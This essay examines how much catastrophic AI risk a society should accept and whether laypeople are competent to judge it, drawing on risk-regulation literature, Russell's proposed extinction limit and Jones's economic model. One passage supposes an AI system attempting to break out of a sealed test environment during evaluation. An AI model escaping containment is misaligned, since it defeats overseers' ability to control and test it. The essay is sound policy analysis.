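# How much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable, and whether laypeople are competent to judge it

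## What acceptable risk means, and the argument for lay competence

Acceptable risk is the risk that a society should allow from an activity, given its benefits, the alternatives to it and who bears the harm. The phrase comes from the regulation of dangerous technologies. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, is a critical guide to the ways of deciding what risk is acceptable. The question now arises for artificial intelligence because people inside AI companies say there is a sizeable chance of catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend) at the company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He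 was giving a personal view, and he rates the risk from today's models as low, according to the Financial Express, in *AI could kill all humans*. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. While the size of the risk is disputed, the companies keep deciding whether to train and release the next system, and each decision accepts some chance of disaster, so someone has to decide what chance is low enough.

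On one view, how much catastrophic AI risk to accept is an ethical choice that no technical estimate settles and that ordinary people are competent to make. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "acceptable" and "competent" mean.

### The terms, with a speed limit as the example

Suppose a county is thinking of raising the limit on a rural road from 80 to 100 kilometres an hour. Its engineers work out that the change would save each commuter four minutes a day and kill two more people a year. (The figures are invented.)

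The engineers' figure of two deaths a year is a risk estimate, meaning an estimate of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) also defines risk by likelihood and severity. It leaves benefits out of the definition and considers them only in the choice of what level of risk to accept. A risk estimate can be badly wrong, and a few years of accident records may show that it was.

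Whether saving several thousand drivers four minutes a day is worth two lives is a value judgment, meaning a judgment about what matters, how much it matters, and what may be done to whom. Whether it matters that one of the dead will probably be a cyclist, who saves no time, is also a value judgment.

The acceptable risk on this road is the risk the county ought to allow after weighing all that. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, thought the phrase "acceptable level of risk" so misleading that people might do best to avoid it. He argued that people accept a course of action that carries a risk, not the risk in isolation. For example, someone who accepts the risk of driving will take on more of it to pass a slow car, and may reduce it by waiting until well after the bars close to drive home, if waiting is little trouble. Similarly, when the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed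 the standards set by government and independent bodies in the 1980s, it found no fixed level of risk that would suit every case.

Tolerated risk is the risk that people in fact put up with, such as the deaths the road already causes at 80. They may have thought about it and decided that the road is worth it. They may also have had no say, or lack the money to live anywhere else. Fischhoff compares a middle-aged worker who chose to live beside a plant for the cheap rent and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the same plant opened next door. Both put up with the same exposure, but it takes a further argument to show that both exposures are acceptable. British safety regulators blur the distinction a little by calling a risk "tolerable" when people accept it until a better trade-off is available. By itself, continued AI development shows only that the world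 tolerates its risks at present.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of a harm, above which an activity should not go ahead. Koessler and colleagues give two examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

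A speed limit differs from a risk threshold because it caps speed, which is easy to measure and tends to rise with danger, without stating how many deaths are acceptable. Most of the limits that AI companies had set when Koessler and colleagues wrote were similar. They were capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things, and the companies did not appear to have stated what likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. But a county that sets a speed limit of 100 accepts some number of deaths even if nobody writes the number down, and a company that releases a model likewise accepts some level of risk.

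Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, the permanent loss of human control or human extinction. People who quote a figure for it do not always mean the same event. Hubinger's figure is for extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which some people might survive. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 open letter, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, names only extinction, which it places alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A person could reasonably accept a chance of one of these events and refuse the same chance of another.

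### The argument in four premises

Here, a layperson is someone without technical training in the hazard being judged, so a nuclear engineer is a layperson about AI. The argument for lay competence is that laypeople can judge how much catastrophic AI risk is acceptable.

1. No risk estimate fixes how much risk is acceptable.
2. The choice that remains is moral, and technical training gives no special authority over it.
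3. Lay judgments of risk respond to features that matter morally.
4. Laypeople can make the judgment without the technical knowledge they lack.

Therefore laypeople are competent to make it.

In the county road example, the first premise means that two councillors can agree that the new limit will kill two people a year and vote opposite ways without either being wrong about traffic. People often mix the estimate and the value judgment when they speak. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, said there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction and called that "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Someone could share his 10% estimate and still reject the judgment that it is ridiculously high. Economists who work on the problem make the same distinction. *The Economics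 of p(doom)* (2025), whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, asks, as a normative question, how large that probability could be before a benevolent social planner would refuse to accept it in exchange for faster growth. The answer depends on how much the planner values growth and how bad they think extinction is. The estimate is still necessary, because a council can't make an informed choice about the new limit without some idea of how many people the limit would kill.

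The first half of the second premise is easier to accept than the second. Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs that anyone setting a level of acceptable AI risk must address: how to weigh potential harms against benefits, how to handle uncertainty about both, and how much the cost of safety measures should count. Measuring an AI system cannot settle these. Even the form of the rule reflects an ethical view, usually an unstated one. A regulator might set a numerical limit, require that risk be as low as reasonably practicable, or ask whether the people affected have consented, and these approaches can lead to different decisions about the same hazard.

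A sceptic will mainly object to the second half of the premise, that technical training gives no special authority. Engineers do know more about what the harms and benefits would be like, and years of handling a hazard may teach a person something about how to weigh it. But engineers can pass on their factual knowledge, and it is doubtful that their experience makes them better at weighing the hazard. Fischhoff argued that experts cannot claim to know the public's values accurately, because they meet the public so irregularly and live so differently, and that they can too easily report what they would like the public to want. He proposed that political judgment first determine which kinds of trade-off between risk and benefit are acceptable, and that scientific judgment then estimate whether a given technology meets that standard. The premise leaves open whether anyone else, such as a moral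 philosopher, has the authority that engineers lack.

If both premises hold, engineers have no better claim to judge acceptable risk than anyone else, but everyone might still judge it badly. The third premise has to show that laypeople can judge it well. It draws on studies in which psychologists had people rate technologies on many qualities and say how safe each ought to be. Fischhoff, who helped to begin that research, reports that laypeople want more safety when a risk is unfamiliar, evokes dread, seems poorly understood by science or has been imposed on them. Whether a risk is imposed plainly matters morally, and it is the difference between the worker by the plant gate and the child next door. Fairness and rights matter too. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* lists them among the considerations that agencies often leave out when they frame a risk problem, an omission that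 has led to later disputes.

Dread is a harder case, and Fischhoff declined to say that regulators should hold dreaded technologies to a stricter standard merely because the public wants it. He wrote that one might require more benefit from such a technology to compensate people for living with the dread, or one might think that a technology is not responsible for how people feel about it. He called the choice a matter of regulatory philosophy. So the safest version of the third premise is that a good part of what influences lay judgments is morally relevant and the rest is open to argument.

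The fourth premise requires that laypeople can be told the conclusions they need without having the training that produced them. It does not claim that ignorance does no harm, which would be false. A commuter can judge whether four minutes are worth two lives without knowing how to calculate a braking distance, but only because engineers have done the calculation and told her the result. *what an ai citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the work this way. It argues that citizens' assemblies (groups of ordinary people who meet to deliberate on a public question) are exceptionally well suited to saying how much risk a society is prepared to bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which needs speed and specialists.

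Conveying the risk to laypeople is harder with AI than with driving, and the argument looks weakest here. Experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe, some deny that a meaningful estimate exists, and "loss of control" needs explaining before anyone can weigh it. Without the fourth premise, laypeople might care about all the right things but apply that care to an imagined hazard. The premise's defenders can accept that people need time and help. Fischhoff wanted something closer to a jury than a survey, with a random sample of citizens deliberating on behalf of the rest.

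### Being competent, having the right to decide, and being correct

Three claims are often made together: that laypeople are competent to judge how much AI risk is acceptable, that they have a right to decide it, and that the answers they now give pollsters are correct. The four premises support only the claim about competence, which means being able to make the judgment reasonably well in decent conditions.

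Everyday cases show the difference between being competent to judge, having the right to decide, and being correct. A retired judge who follows a trial in the newspaper may be competent to judge it but has no right to decide it. A patient who refuses an operation for a foolish reason still has the right to refuse. A competent juror will get some verdicts wrong.

Much of the current writing on AI and the public is about the right to decide. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, argues that people are owed a say in what they are being protected from and what their lives are being disrupted for. That reason would hold even if they judged rather badly. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that the outside evaluators whom AI companies have promised to admit would judge against risk thresholds that the companies themselves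 define. They worry that no rival company or government would find this reassuring, and that worry would remain even if the people who set the thresholds were unusually wise. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set the limits. Someone who accepts the four premises can agree with them, because a regulator can hold the power to decide and still take its values from the public.

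Fischhoff's proposal gives lay values real authority but gives no individual layperson a veto. He described it as "for the people" and denied that it could be "by the people", at least in the sense of asking everyone about every technology. There are too many technologies, and their effects are too complicated. Anyone who could stop a plant by withholding consent would also have a strong reason to hold out for more compensation than they would normally think fair. So a sample of citizens would set the general standards, and officials would apply them after setting aside the values of people whose fear of risk, or carelessness about it, is well outside the normal range.

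A Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026 found that 55% of Americans called a slowdown in AI development a good thing and 13% a bad one, as The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A reader can accept all four premises and still think the 55% are mistaken. Fischhoff warned that standard surveys of people without settled views capture "fragmentary opinions" and present them as deeply held values. A poll result therefore does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Muddled answers to one poll also don't show that the people who gave them are incapable of better ones.

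Three objections concern lay competence itself. First, lay judgments of risk follow feeling, so what looks like moral sensitivity may be little more than liking or disliking a technology. Second, people's stated preferences change with how the question is asked, which suggests they may have no settled judgment to consult. Third, people who misunderstand how AI works may report values distorted by their mistakes, in which case it isn't enough to correct the facts and keep the reported values.

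## Why a risk estimate does not settle what is acceptable

Those objections matter only if the first premise is true. If a good enough estimate of the danger also settled how much danger a society should accept, laypeople would have nothing left to judge.

Many people who manage hazards have hoped for a number that would settle which risks are acceptable. Fischhoff lists the benefits. Designers would have a clear target. Regulators would settle the political and ethical questions once, when they set the standard, and their technical staff could then check compliance mechanically. The public could see how well the standard protected them without learning how the plant works. These advantages are real, and regulators must do without them if no such number exists.

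### Three ways of deciding, and the values in each

In a 1980 guide, Fischhoff and colleagues sorted the methods of deciding which risks are acceptable into three groups. In professional judgment, technical experts devise the solution. In bootstrapping, people use past precedents to guide the new decision. In formal analysis, such as cost-benefit analysis, analysts model the problem and calculate the best choice. Fischhoff and colleagues rated each method against seven requirements, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and concluded that none is infallible.

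The county relies on professional judgment if it simply asks its traffic engineer what to do about the road. Suppose she draws on design manuals, long experience and a sense of what the county will pay, and recommends a limit of 90 and a crash barrier on the worst bend. She has also decided that a barrier is worth its cost there but not on the next bend. Her recommendation may be excellent, but the councillors never see that decision, and she may hardly have noticed making it.

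Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, describe a proposal by Stephen Breyer, a justice of the US Supreme Court, for a small central group of experienced civil servants to bring uniformity to highly technical areas of risk regulation. Breyer thought that public misperception and poor mathematical understanding pushed Congress and the agencies into spending heavily on negligible risks. Kunreuther and Slovic agree that technical analysis makes decisions better informed and more consistent, but they deny that it can resolve conflicts over values. They seem right. Breyer's group could show that one agency spends far more to save a life than another does, but it could not settle through technical skill whether that is a mistake. The answer depends on value judgments, such as whether a risk imposed on a child is worse than one that an adult knowingly takes on.

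Bootstrapping sets the standard for acceptable risk from society's record instead of an expert's judgment. If a country has lived for decades with dams and air travel, the reasoning goes, it has probably found a reasonable balance between their risks and benefits, and a new technology should meet the same standard. The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt at this when he compared the risks people take voluntarily with those that others impose on them. The method has the advantage of using what people did instead of what an official imagines they want. But it rests on a hidden value judgment that the old balances were good ones, so it counts even the exposure of a child whose parents could not afford to move away from a plant as a precedent.

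The precedents also vary, as the Environmental Protection Agency found when it surveyed existing standards. Fischhoff thought uniform standards would have been worse, "a serious indictment" of the regulatory system, because they would have meant that agencies made the same demands of every technology, whatever its benefits. The nearest precedent for catastrophic AI risk may be nuclear weapons, and few people would consider the dangers of the Cold War a tradeoff worth repeating.

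Formal analysis looks more neutral because it ends in a calculation. In a cost-benefit analysis of the road, the analyst puts a money value on the commuters' minutes and on the two deaths, and compares the totals. Fischhoff points out in *Risk*, a guide to risk controversies, that analysts seldom remind readers that these totals ignore who gains and who loses. The usual defence of totals is the potential Pareto improvement principle, which holds that an action is acceptable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they ever do. The commuters could compensate the cyclist's family and still be better off, but the principle doesn't require them to. Fischhoff notes that the losers may not trust gains and losses to even out over many decisions, especially if they expect to keep losing.

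American law has given opposite answers on whether cost should count in deciding how much risk is acceptable. An executive order required cost-benefit analysis of major federal regulations, with no attention to which individuals bore the costs. In a case about emissions of vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, a court barred the Environmental Protection Agency from considering the cost or feasibility of compliance when it set the acceptable level of risk. The agency could therefore be legally required to use a correct cost analysis of a pollutant for one purpose and disregard it for another.

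A careful analyst can address these faults of crude cost-benefit analysis by giving extra weight to losses that fall on the poor, or by adding a penalty for very large accidents. The best thing about formal analysis is that the weights are on the page, where others can dispute them. But a calculation that includes a penalty for catastrophe gives the right answer only if the penalty is the right size, and no accident record shows what that size is. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that choosing a method is itself a political decision, with "a distinct message about who should rule and what should matter".

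They also concluded, as Fischhoff later did with his example of the driver, that people accept options, not risks in isolation. Suppose an AI company can either release a system now, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or never release it. Someone who expects enormous benefits might accept the 1%. But if the company could also spend a year on safety work and reduce the chance to 0.1%, the same person may well refuse to let it release today, because a better option is available, even though the risk of releasing today is still 1%. Whoever writes the list of options therefore has a good deal of control over the answer, which is why Fischhoff and colleagues traced some of the most bitter political debates to disputes over how to define the problem.

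### Choosing what to count

Someone has to decide what a risk estimate will count before anyone can compare it with a standard. Kunreuther and Slovic take an example from the risk analysts Richard Wilson and Edmund Crouch. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mines became much less risky measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier measured by deaths per employee.

Coal mining can become safer per ton and more dangerous per miner at the same time, because deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by the tons each miner digs. In an invented example, 10,000 miners dig ten million tons in a year and 20 of them die. Twenty years later, with better machines, 4,000 miners dig the same amount and nine die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 2 to 0.9, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 2 to 2.25. A government that needs a certain amount of coal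 has reason to prefer the measure per ton, and a union leader has reason to prefer the measure per miner. A more accurate count of deaths would not show that either has chosen the wrong measure. The National Academies warn that a description of a risk built around one perspective will be inadequate for people with a very different one.

The same manoeuvre is possible with AI. Suppose that each new model carries a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and that companies release ten models a year, so the yearly chance is about 1%. Safety work then halves the risk per model, but the companies now release fifty models a year, so the yearly chance rises to about 2.5%. A company could truthfully report that its models are twice as safe as before, even though the public's yearly risk has more than doubled.

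Even counting deaths involves a choice, since it treats all deaths alike. Kunreuther and Slovic ask whether fifty deaths in fifty separate car crashes are equivalent to fifty deaths in one plane crash, and whether death from cancer is worse than death on the road. Measuring the harm of extinction also requires choosing whether to count only the eight billion people who would die or also everyone who would otherwise have been born later. Two people who choose differently could agree on the probability of extinction and still disagree greatly about the size of the harm.

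### One gamble under three rules

Perhaps people disagree about acceptable risk only because they have poor information, and would reach the same answer if they agreed on the options, the measure and the numbers. An invented case tests this. A company can release an AI system that will certainly save 20 million lives by curing a disease, but the release also carries a 1% chance of killing one billion people. Everyone accepts both figures, and both are correct.

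One possible rule is to choose the option with the fewest expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths multiplied by their probability. One per cent of a billion is 10 million, which is less than the 20 million who would die without the system, so the company should release it. This rule gives every life the same weight, and following it avoids letting 20 million people die because the alternative is frightening. But 10 million is an average over many imagined repetitions of the gamble. The company would take it only once, and the release would kill either nobody or a billion people.

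Another rule is that no one may run more than a one in a million chance of a disaster on this scale. The release is 10,000 times over that cap, so the company must hold back even if the system would save 500 million lives, because benefits play no part in the rule. Its defenders can argue that a society might never recover from some losses, and that anyone who keeps taking favourable gambles of this kind will probably suffer one. A hundred gambles with a 1% risk each carry about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the risk estimate does not determine whether the cap should be one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. Fischhoff gives one in a million as an example of a pollution limit, but that figure is the chance that a particular person dies after living at a plant's boundary for 70 years. Applying it to the death of a billion people is another value judgment.

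A third rule forbids risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it. Nobody has asked the billion people, so the company must again hold back. Similarly, a surgeon who risked a healthy stranger's life without consent to help a patient would be in serious trouble, even if the odds had been good. But taken literally, the rule would also close most roads, because driving endangers people who have not agreed to the risk. It is hard to work out what sort of agreement the rule could reasonably require.

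The cap and the consent rule agree here only by coincidence, as a few changes to the case show.

| Case | Fewest expected deaths | Cap of one in a million | No gamble without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance, 20 million saved | Release | Hold back | Hold back |
| 3% chance, 20 million saved | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |
| One in ten million chance, 20 million saved | Release | Release | Hold back |
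| 1% chance, 20 million saved, everyone at risk has agreed | Release | Hold back | Release |

Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Suppose the billion deaths, if they happened, would fall at random on a world of eight billion people, so that each person faces a one in 800 chance of being killed. For someone with the disease, the benefit far outweighs that risk, since the alternative is certain death. A healthy person takes the same risk and gains nothing, so the release fails Fischhoff's test. It might pass if healthy people also received a large enough benefit, but that would make no difference under the cap.

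How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the rule. For someone who wants the fewest expected deaths, the break-even point is a 2% chance, so when experts disagree over whether the true figure is 1% or 3%, the answer decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under the cap, the disagreement doesn't matter, because both figures are thousands of times too high.

The table also partly supports the sceptic, because at 3% all three rules give the same answer. If every rule a sensible person might hold gives the same answer, the estimate settles the question for practical purposes, and asking the public to weigh it would add little. One example is a one in two chance of extinction in exchange for slightly better translation software. The first premise is still true in that case, because preferring survival to better software depends on values, but nobody disputes those values. The premise matters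 when the risk is high enough to alarm people and the benefits are large enough to tempt them. People who put the chance of AI catastrophe at a few per cent and also expect AI to cure diseases are roughly in that position.

### Values inside the estimate

Real estimates, unlike the exact figures in the invented case, rest on incomplete evidence. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s that this lets values influence the estimate itself. They call the problem inductive risk, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on evidence that does not prove it.

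In a classic 1953 paper, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a scientific claim certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a scientist should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug would kill people.

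The same thing happens in testing an AI system. Suppose an evaluator gives a system 20 chances to break out of a sealed test environment, and it never succeeds. She can rule out a true success rate above about 14% with 95% confidence, but only rates above about 21% with 99% confidence. If the company's policy is to release the system once she has ruled out rates above 15%, the same 20 results lead to release at 95% confidence but not at 99%. To choose between these levels, someone has to compare the harm of releasing a dangerous system with the harm of holding back a safe one.

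Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a claim is and leave the decision to others. The evaluator should follow his advice and publish both figures, since that would remove much of her own attitude to error from the result. But Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability means accepting a claim about the probability. His argument matters here because the evaluator made choices before she had anything to report. She chose the test environments, how hard to push the system and what would count as breaking out, and publishing two confidence levels does not reveal those choices.

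Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, traced such choices in research on dioxins, a family of toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A researcher has to classify the borderline slides before she can report a probability. Tending to call them cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while tending to call them harmless could leave people exposed.

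In 1983 the US National Research Council published a guide to risk assessment, known as the Redbook, which separated assessing a risk from deciding how to manage it and reserved the assessment for experts. Yet the committee that wrote it also listed many "inference options", the choices assessors make to bridge gaps in the evidence, and acknowledged that policy considerations affect some of them. Shrader-Frechette (1995), in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, calls these choices value judgments. She suspects that the blander name helped the committee avoid the obvious conclusion that people whose welfare depends on the choices should have a say in them.

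One of her examples concerns the burden of proof. In 1992 the US Department of Energy assessed Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as a site for high-level radioactive waste. It told its scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, with no option to say they did not know, and to call it suitable if they could not prove it unsuitable. Yet the peer reviewers unanimously warned of substantial uncertainties about future earthquakes and volcanic activity that standard statistics could not quantify. Even if the geologists did their work impeccably, the rule for handling ignorance favoured the site, and that rule did not come from geology. A company that releases an AI model whenever its tests find no sign of danger likewise puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is dangerous.

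### Whether experts see the real risk

Shrader-Frechette (1990), in *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, argues that all risk is perceived, by experts as much as by anyone else, although some perceptions are better than others. She uses the name "Expert-Judgment Strategy" for the opposing view that experts see the real risk while the public sees a distorted version. Some people hold this view even though they accept that assessors make choices. Officials who adopt it treat opposition to a technology as a public-relations problem, because they assume that only the opponents' perceptions need to change.

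Shrader-Frechette describes an activist who opposes nuclear power because American law limits the industry's liability to about 1% of the possible losses from a catastrophe. One could say that he exaggerates the danger, since a catastrophe is unlikely, or that he has correctly spotted a real risk, that of not receiving full compensation. She points out that the remedy on either reading is to repeal the limit. Teaching him the probability of an accident would not address his concern.

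She disputes the experts' claim to know the actual risk mainly because their estimates are poor. New technologies have short track records, and a short record without accidents does not prove that accidents are improbable. Estimates of a single risk typically vary by a factor of between a hundred and a million. When the Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that people exposed to pressed wood treated with formaldehyde could face a cancer risk of two in 10,000 over ten years, experts at Harvard called the assessment premature, while scientists at the American Cancer Society said it was too low. She adds in her 1995 paper that experts are as prone as laypeople to errors such as overconfidence.

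Some of her reasons prove less than she wants. She argues that nobody can distinguish risks from perceptions of risk, partly because a person who believes she is likely to get cancer may suffer stress that makes cancer more likely. But a belief can change a risk only if the two are different things. She also says that a death shows how accurate earlier estimates were, but an estimate can be accurate only about something other than itself. Her more modest claim holds: nobody reaches the risk except through estimates that involve judgment. This is enough to defeat the Expert-Judgment Strategy. It applies especially to AI, because reactors have operating histories, while Hubinger and Abbass have no record of past extinctions that could settle their disagreement.

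Kunreuther and Slovic deny that "real risk" exists, and they count voluntariness and fairness among the attributes of a risk, alongside its probability and consequences. Their usage draws attention to things that technical assessments leave out, but it makes the disagreement harder to describe. If "risk" already includes fairness, nobody can ask whether a risk estimate settles what is fair, because a complete estimate would have to contain the answer. The narrower meaning, likelihood and severity, avoids this problem and still lets people object that a risk is unfair when they judge whether to accept it.

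### What remains of the premise

An opponent can use inductive risk against the argument for lay competence, in which engineers estimate the risk and laypeople weigh it. If the engineers' values have affected the estimate, they have already partly weighed the risk on laypeople's behalf. A cautious assessor and a bold one could produce different figures from the same evidence. Fischhoff and colleagues concede that facts and values often cannot be cleanly separated, because people's values influence which facts they look for and how they interpret them, but they think that trying to separate the two greatly clarifies debates about risk.

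The objection does not affect the first premise, because an estimate can depend on value judgments and still leave open how much risk is acceptable. The value judgments that enter through inductive risk mostly concern error, such as how bad it would be to call a dangerous system safe. They do not settle whether saving 20 million people for certain justifies a 1% chance of a billion deaths. The three rules gave conflicting answers to that question even with exact figures, so removing every value judgment from the estimate would not have resolved the conflict.

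This weakens the fourth premise, which relies on experts to tell laypeople what they need to know. Douglas offers a partial repair by distinguishing between letting values decide how much evidence is enough and letting values stand in for evidence. Assessors may ask for more tests because extinction would be terrible, but they must not raise their estimate of its probability for that reason, or lower it because the technology is exciting. If they keep to this, estimating a risk and choosing whether to take it remain different activities, even though values play a part in both.

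Shrader-Frechette thinks the public should not do the science, but she suggests another way for it to take part. Citizens and agencies would agree in advance on default options, the standard assumptions that assessors use when they lack evidence. For AI, a group of citizens might decide whether evaluators should treat an untested ability as present or absent, or how confident evaluators must be before a company may release a system. Laypeople could reasonably answer such questions, because the answers depend on who should suffer if the evaluators are wrong.

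Other defaults are harder to leave to laypeople. One of her examples is how to extrapolate from animals given high doses of a chemical to people exposed to low ones. Laypeople can say which error they would rather risk, but they cannot tell which methods of extrapolation are biologically plausible, so toxicologists have to rule out the implausible ones first and explain which way each remaining method is likely to err. AI evaluators would have to do the same when they extrapolate from a test environment to the real world. That is much more to explain than the single figure of two deaths a year that the county's engineers gave the council.

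## Where the numbers for tolerable AI risk come from now

People who build AI often estimate the chance of catastrophe but seldom say what chance they would accept. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several estimates besides Hubinger's. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The safety researcher Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI.

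These are estimates of different things. Hubinger's covers the next decade, while Amodei's has no date and describes a vaguer event. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, told NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* that company heads estimate a 10% to 50% chance of extinction if they succeed in building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Readers can't infer much about the next ten years from that estimate unless they also know how likely the companies are to succeed. Russell has said he cannot tell where the widely quoted figures come from, and he called one of them, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25%, a best guess. None of these numbers is a limit on acceptable risk, but Russell has proposed one.

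### Russell's one in 100 million

In December 2025 Russell gave pre-trial testimony in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said the human race would accept as reasonable an extinction risk closer to one in 100 million per year. He explained the figure to Whitworth in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, starting from nuclear power. If society accepts a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million, he reasoned, its limit for extinction should lie somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

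The argument bootstraps from a precedent, so it works only if regulators struck a good bargain over nuclear power. Sources also give different figures for that precedent. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports Russell as saying that European plants must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million a year. *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch's column about Russell's proposal, gives the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million. Applied to that figure, the same tenfold step gives a limit of one in ten million for extinction.

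The next step, from a meltdown to extinction, tightens the limit by a factor of ten to a hundred. Nuclear engineering provides no basis for deciding how much stricter the limit should be. If a very bad meltdown kills 10,000 people, extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many, so a limit that fell in proportion to the number of deaths would be about one in eight trillion a year. A reactor at Russell's starting figure would cause an average of one death every thousand years, whereas an AI industry at his limit would cause an average of 80 a year. Someone who gives every life equal weight could fairly call his limit lax, and someone who also counts the people who would never be born would consider it even more lax.

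Russell's limit also leaves out benefits. Koch says people accept the reactor risk because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable. AI's safeguards are not quantifiable in that way, which is a reason to be stricter. Its benefits might be much larger than a power station's, which could be a reason to be more lenient. Russell may be right to use a cap that ignores benefits, but the reactor standard does not justify that choice.

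Like the coal-mining figures, the limit needs a unit. If a regulator allowed each of ten AI companies a one in 100 million chance of causing extinction, the world would face about one in ten million, which is the figure Russell gives for a single meltdown. The unit also affects how far AI seems to be from the standard. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but Mint reported that he said in New Delhi they were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing a 10% to 50% chance by one in 100 million gives the New Delhi figure, but it compares a total chance with a yearly limit. A 10% chance spread over ten years is about 1% a year, or a million times the limit.

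In his testimony, Russell gave a second reason for the figure, that AI should pose no more risk than asteroids and similar background dangers. Nobody chose the asteroid risk or makes money from it, though, and governments pay for telescopes to look for asteroids. A person could accept a natural danger she can't prevent and still refuse an equal one that a company wants to add. Adding an AI risk equal to the natural risk would also double the total.

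Russell's statement about what the human race "would accept" is a prediction of how people would answer if asked. He cites no survey in the exchange that PC Gamer quotes. The reactor standard is weak evidence for his prediction, since regulators chose that number and most people have probably never heard of it. A poll that finds support for slowing AI down doesn't show what level of risk people would accept either. Axios makes a similar but safer guess, that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Researchers could ask the public about Russell's figure directly, although people may not have stable views about the difference between one in a million and one in 100 million.

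For someone who thinks there should be a cap, these doubts hardly matter at present. If Russell's limit were raised 100,000-fold, to one in a thousand a year, it would still rule out a technology with a 1% annual risk. The value judgments would begin to matter if safety work made AI vastly safer. At an estimated risk of one in 50 million a year, AI would meet a limit of one in ten million but exceed Russell's.

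### Jones's model, in which a one in three chance can be acceptable

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones weighs AI's benefits against its risks by asking how long a society should use a technology that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, by 10% a year, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time, which ends the danger and lets people keep the level of consumption they have reached.

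In Jones's model, one more year of AI gives people 10% more consumption in exchange for a 1% chance of dying. The trade is worthwhile if a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about six times a year's consumption today, so a society like the United States should start using AI. As people get richer, they gain less from extra goods and have more to lose by dying, so the multiple rises, and they should stop using AI when it reaches ten.

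How soon that happens depends on a parameter called gamma, which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If gamma is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. If it is 2, the dollar is worth a quarter as much, and if it is 3, an eighth.

| Gamma | Consumption when society should stop | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
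| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When gamma is 1, the value of a year of life is six plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set at 1. The logarithm rises by 0.1 a year, so the value takes 40 years to rise from six to ten. With a 1% risk each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is about 67%. When gamma is 2, the value of a year of life is seven times consumption, minus one, so it reaches ten once consumption has risen by 57%.

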